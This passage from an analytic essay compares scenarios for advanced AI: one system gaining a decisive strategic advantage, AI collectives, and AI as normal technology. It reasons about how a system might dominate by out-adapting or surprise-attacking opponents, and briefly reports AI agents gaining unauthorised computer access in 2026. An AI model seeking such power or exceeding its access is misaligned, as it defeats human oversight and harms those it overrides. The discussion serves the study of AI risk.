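In the second scenario, a single system gains what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. He lists strategy, hacking, persuasion, technological research and making money among the abilities that would help. The system needs several of these skills together and has to stay ahead of everyone who might stop it, but it doesn't need to surpass people at everything.

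*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a lead would last. Developers usually train an AI system as if the world would stay the same after its release, but people, institutions and other machines respond to what the system does. In one example, three rival AI systems book restaurant tables in San Francisco. They learn to make false bookings so that their own users always get a table, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Although every system carries out its instructions perfectly, hundreds of people can't get a table while fully booked restaurants have empty ones.

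Trivedi and colleagues call this *self-undermining*. The harder a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason it gives them to change that behaviour. For example, suppose a trader's aggressiveness in bargaining is x. Her past records suggest that she will gain 10x, but customers respond by going elsewhere, which costs her x². Her actual gain is

10x − x²

At an aggressiveness of 5, the gain predicted from the old records is 50, but she gains 25. At 8, the prediction is 80, but she gains only 16. Someone who trained a machine on those records would make it increasingly aggressive and be surprised by the smaller gains.

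A cleverer machine would notice that customers were leaving, and stop at 5. Trivedi and colleagues answer that no system can fully predict how others will respond. Nobody has past data on how people behave around a superintelligence, people may change their behaviour because they know it is predicting them, and there are too many combinations of responses to work through. These are good reasons to expect surprises, but a machine doesn't have to predict every response in advance if it can watch what happens and adjust faster than anyone else.

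Speed is the most serious difficulty for Trivedi and colleagues' argument. Their proof assumes that the other parties make their best response, and it applies only when those responses are strong enough to outweigh the system's direct gain. Suppose a system finds one new weakness in its opponents' defences every day, and they take 90 days to repair each one. It will have about 90 weaknesses to exploit at any time, even though its opponents eventually repair all of them. If they also have machines and repair each one in two hours, it will usually have none. Trivedi and colleagues observe that developers can change an AI system's behaviour in days, while laws, skills and customs take weeks, months or years to change. They present this gap as an obstacle to cooperation, but it could be a great advantage to a system that wasn't trying to cooperate.

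Self-undermining applies to contests that continue, such as trade, but much less to a system that wins by a surprise attack, disabling the other side before anyone can respond.

Trivedi and colleagues add that open societies expect people to be able to challenge important decisions, so a solution imposed by a machine may fail because people resist it. A system that had gained power might ignore legitimacy, but resistance would still matter if the system needed people to run power stations and chip factories. Patel's point that power depends on authority and trust also applies. In 2026, AI agents gained access to real computer systems without permission, which shows that a machine can acquire some power that nobody granted it, though breaking into a computer gives it far less power than controlling the organisation that owns the computer.

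A defender of the goal-achievement view can reply that a truly intelligent agent would cope with opponents who adapt. Genewein and colleagues point out that the Legg–Hutter score includes changing environments that contain other agents, and tasks that require cooperation. They agree, though, that today's mostly static tests are a poor way to develop such abilities.

If the bounded-skill view is right, it would be harder for a single system to dominate, but still possible if the system had a large lead in a few important skills, acted much faster than its opponents, and didn't need their help. We couldn't infer any of these conditions from the system's intelligence, so each needs separate evidence.

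### AI collectives

The third scenario requires much less capability from each machine. In an essay on fully automated firms, Patel (2025) argues that people think too much about how clever a single AI will be and too little about what digital workers can do together. For example, copies of the chief executive could read every report, attend every meeting and share what they learned.

Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about management. A human boss can't talk to 10,000 employees, so information passes through several layers of managers. An AI boss might talk to all of them directly. They also describe a less centralised possibility, in which many specialised AI systems buy and sell services and prices coordinate them, as in human markets. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Evans and colleagues, who expect any intelligence explosion to come from complex societies of interacting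 agents rather than from one isolated machine. If that is right, people will have to design institutions to govern how the systems interact, as well as making each system behave well.

Copies can all make the same mistakes, a weakness that a varied group of people may not have. Suppose 11 reviewers each judge a contract correctly 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote is right about 92 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time if the reviewers are identical copies that make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of similar language models gains from working together. Giving the copies different instructions or training might help, but the more they differ, the less easily they can share what they learn.

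The collective is one of four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues consider. The others are increasing computing power, data and model size; developing a fundamentally new kind of AI; and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. The pathways can reinforce one another. For example, greater efficiency makes it possible to run a larger collective, which might discover a new kind of AI.

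Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress:

| Friction | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate |
| Money, energy or chips run short | Income from AI, and more efficient programs |
| Present methods can't go far enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Larger numbers of better artificial researchers |
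| AI can't form new concepts | Learning from direct contact with the world |
| Nobody can test superhuman ability | AI systems that help to create tests |
| People deliberately slow AI down | Commercial and international competition |

The friction about new concepts is especially relevant to what intelligence is. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a present-day model on as much text as usual, but with scientific knowledge only from before Newton. They doubt it could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. Perhaps machines trained on human writing can combine our concepts very well but can't go beyond them. However, Einstein couldn't have worked out relativity from that text either. Humanity needed centuries of instruments, experiments and arguments, which suggests that a fair test would let a large group of machines build instruments,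 run experiments and argue too.

Collectives fit the bounded-skill view best, because they require no single scale of intelligence and no superhuman individual. A firm could outcompete people by using machines that did ordinary jobs well enough and cost less. That isn't certain, since the machines have to coordinate, finish work reliably and win customers' trust. But if machines can't do certain jobs, those jobs will become bottlenecks, and as Genewein and colleagues note, firms will have more reason to automate them.

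### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, defend the fourth scenario in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly without the other two steps speeding up as much, particularly in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

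Narayanan and Kapoor also think people who argue about superintelligence focus too much on intelligence and too little on power. People have become more powerful through technology without much change in their brains, and they can use AI in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to far surpass people at some tasks, such as chess, but they think trained people are already close to the limit in others. In forecasting elections, for instance, much of the error may come from chance, which no amount of intelligence would remove. They believe firms and governments can keep control of AI with fairly familiar methods, including audits, monitoring and restrictions on what a system may access.

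This scenario requires the effects of intelligence to be bounded. It could still happen with a machine that has a very high Legg–Hutter score, if the machine has to wait for experiments, customers and permission. The bounded-skill view doesn't guarantee this scenario, because limited skills can spread quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result *cognitive industrialisation*, and it wouldn't require models more capable than today's best.

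Cheaper computing doesn't shorten drug trials or make hospitals change their records systems. But the comparison with electricity may lead us to overestimate how long adoption will take. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, whereas an automated firm could start without old buildings, habits or staff. If customers can easily switch to such firms, the old firms' slowness won't delay the effects of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable is more plausible if the law, customers' trust or the need for physical work keeps the new firms out.

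### How much intelligence is enough

Some people hope that superintelligence will solve problems we can't. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft chapter from Stellenbosch University, discusses claims that it will fix the climate and discover all of physics. It also discusses proposals to speed up AI development even if the energy used worsens climate change in the short term. The chapter compares bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees, whose very different abilities suit them to different lives. More of an ability helps an animal only if that ability is useful where the animal lives, and it may be harmful if it takes more energy or produces too much information to sort through.

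The chapter applies the same reasoning to machines, arguing that a system with the greatest possible intelligence of every kind would be little use against climate change, because nobody knows how to build it and it might take too long to reach an answer. People need a more limited system that understands human problems, ignores irrelevant information, and is better than us at the tasks that matter. This argument is persuasive against anyone who thinks only maximal intelligence would be enough, but less so against the hope for superintelligence in general, since a system could be far better than us in many fields without being the best possible system in any of them.

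We can estimate a machine's benefits more clearly by starting with the task. To help with climate change, a machine might design a cheaper battery. It would need to predict how materials behave, choose good experiments and learn from failures. People would still have to build the factories. AlphaFold is already extremely useful in one field, though it can't hold a conversation. To help with the water systems that Fukuyama describes, a machine would instead need to be good at negotiation.

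Likewise, a machine that could help someone create a deadly virus, or disable a country's electricity supply, would be dangerous even if it were bad at poetry and trade. Whether it caused a disaster would depend on its access to laboratories or networks, the people using it, any goals of its own, and the quality of the defences. Once it could defeat those defences, extra ability might add little to that particular danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* sensibly recommends watching a few specific abilities, since a machine could reach a dangerous level in one of them long before anyone agreed that it was superintelligent.
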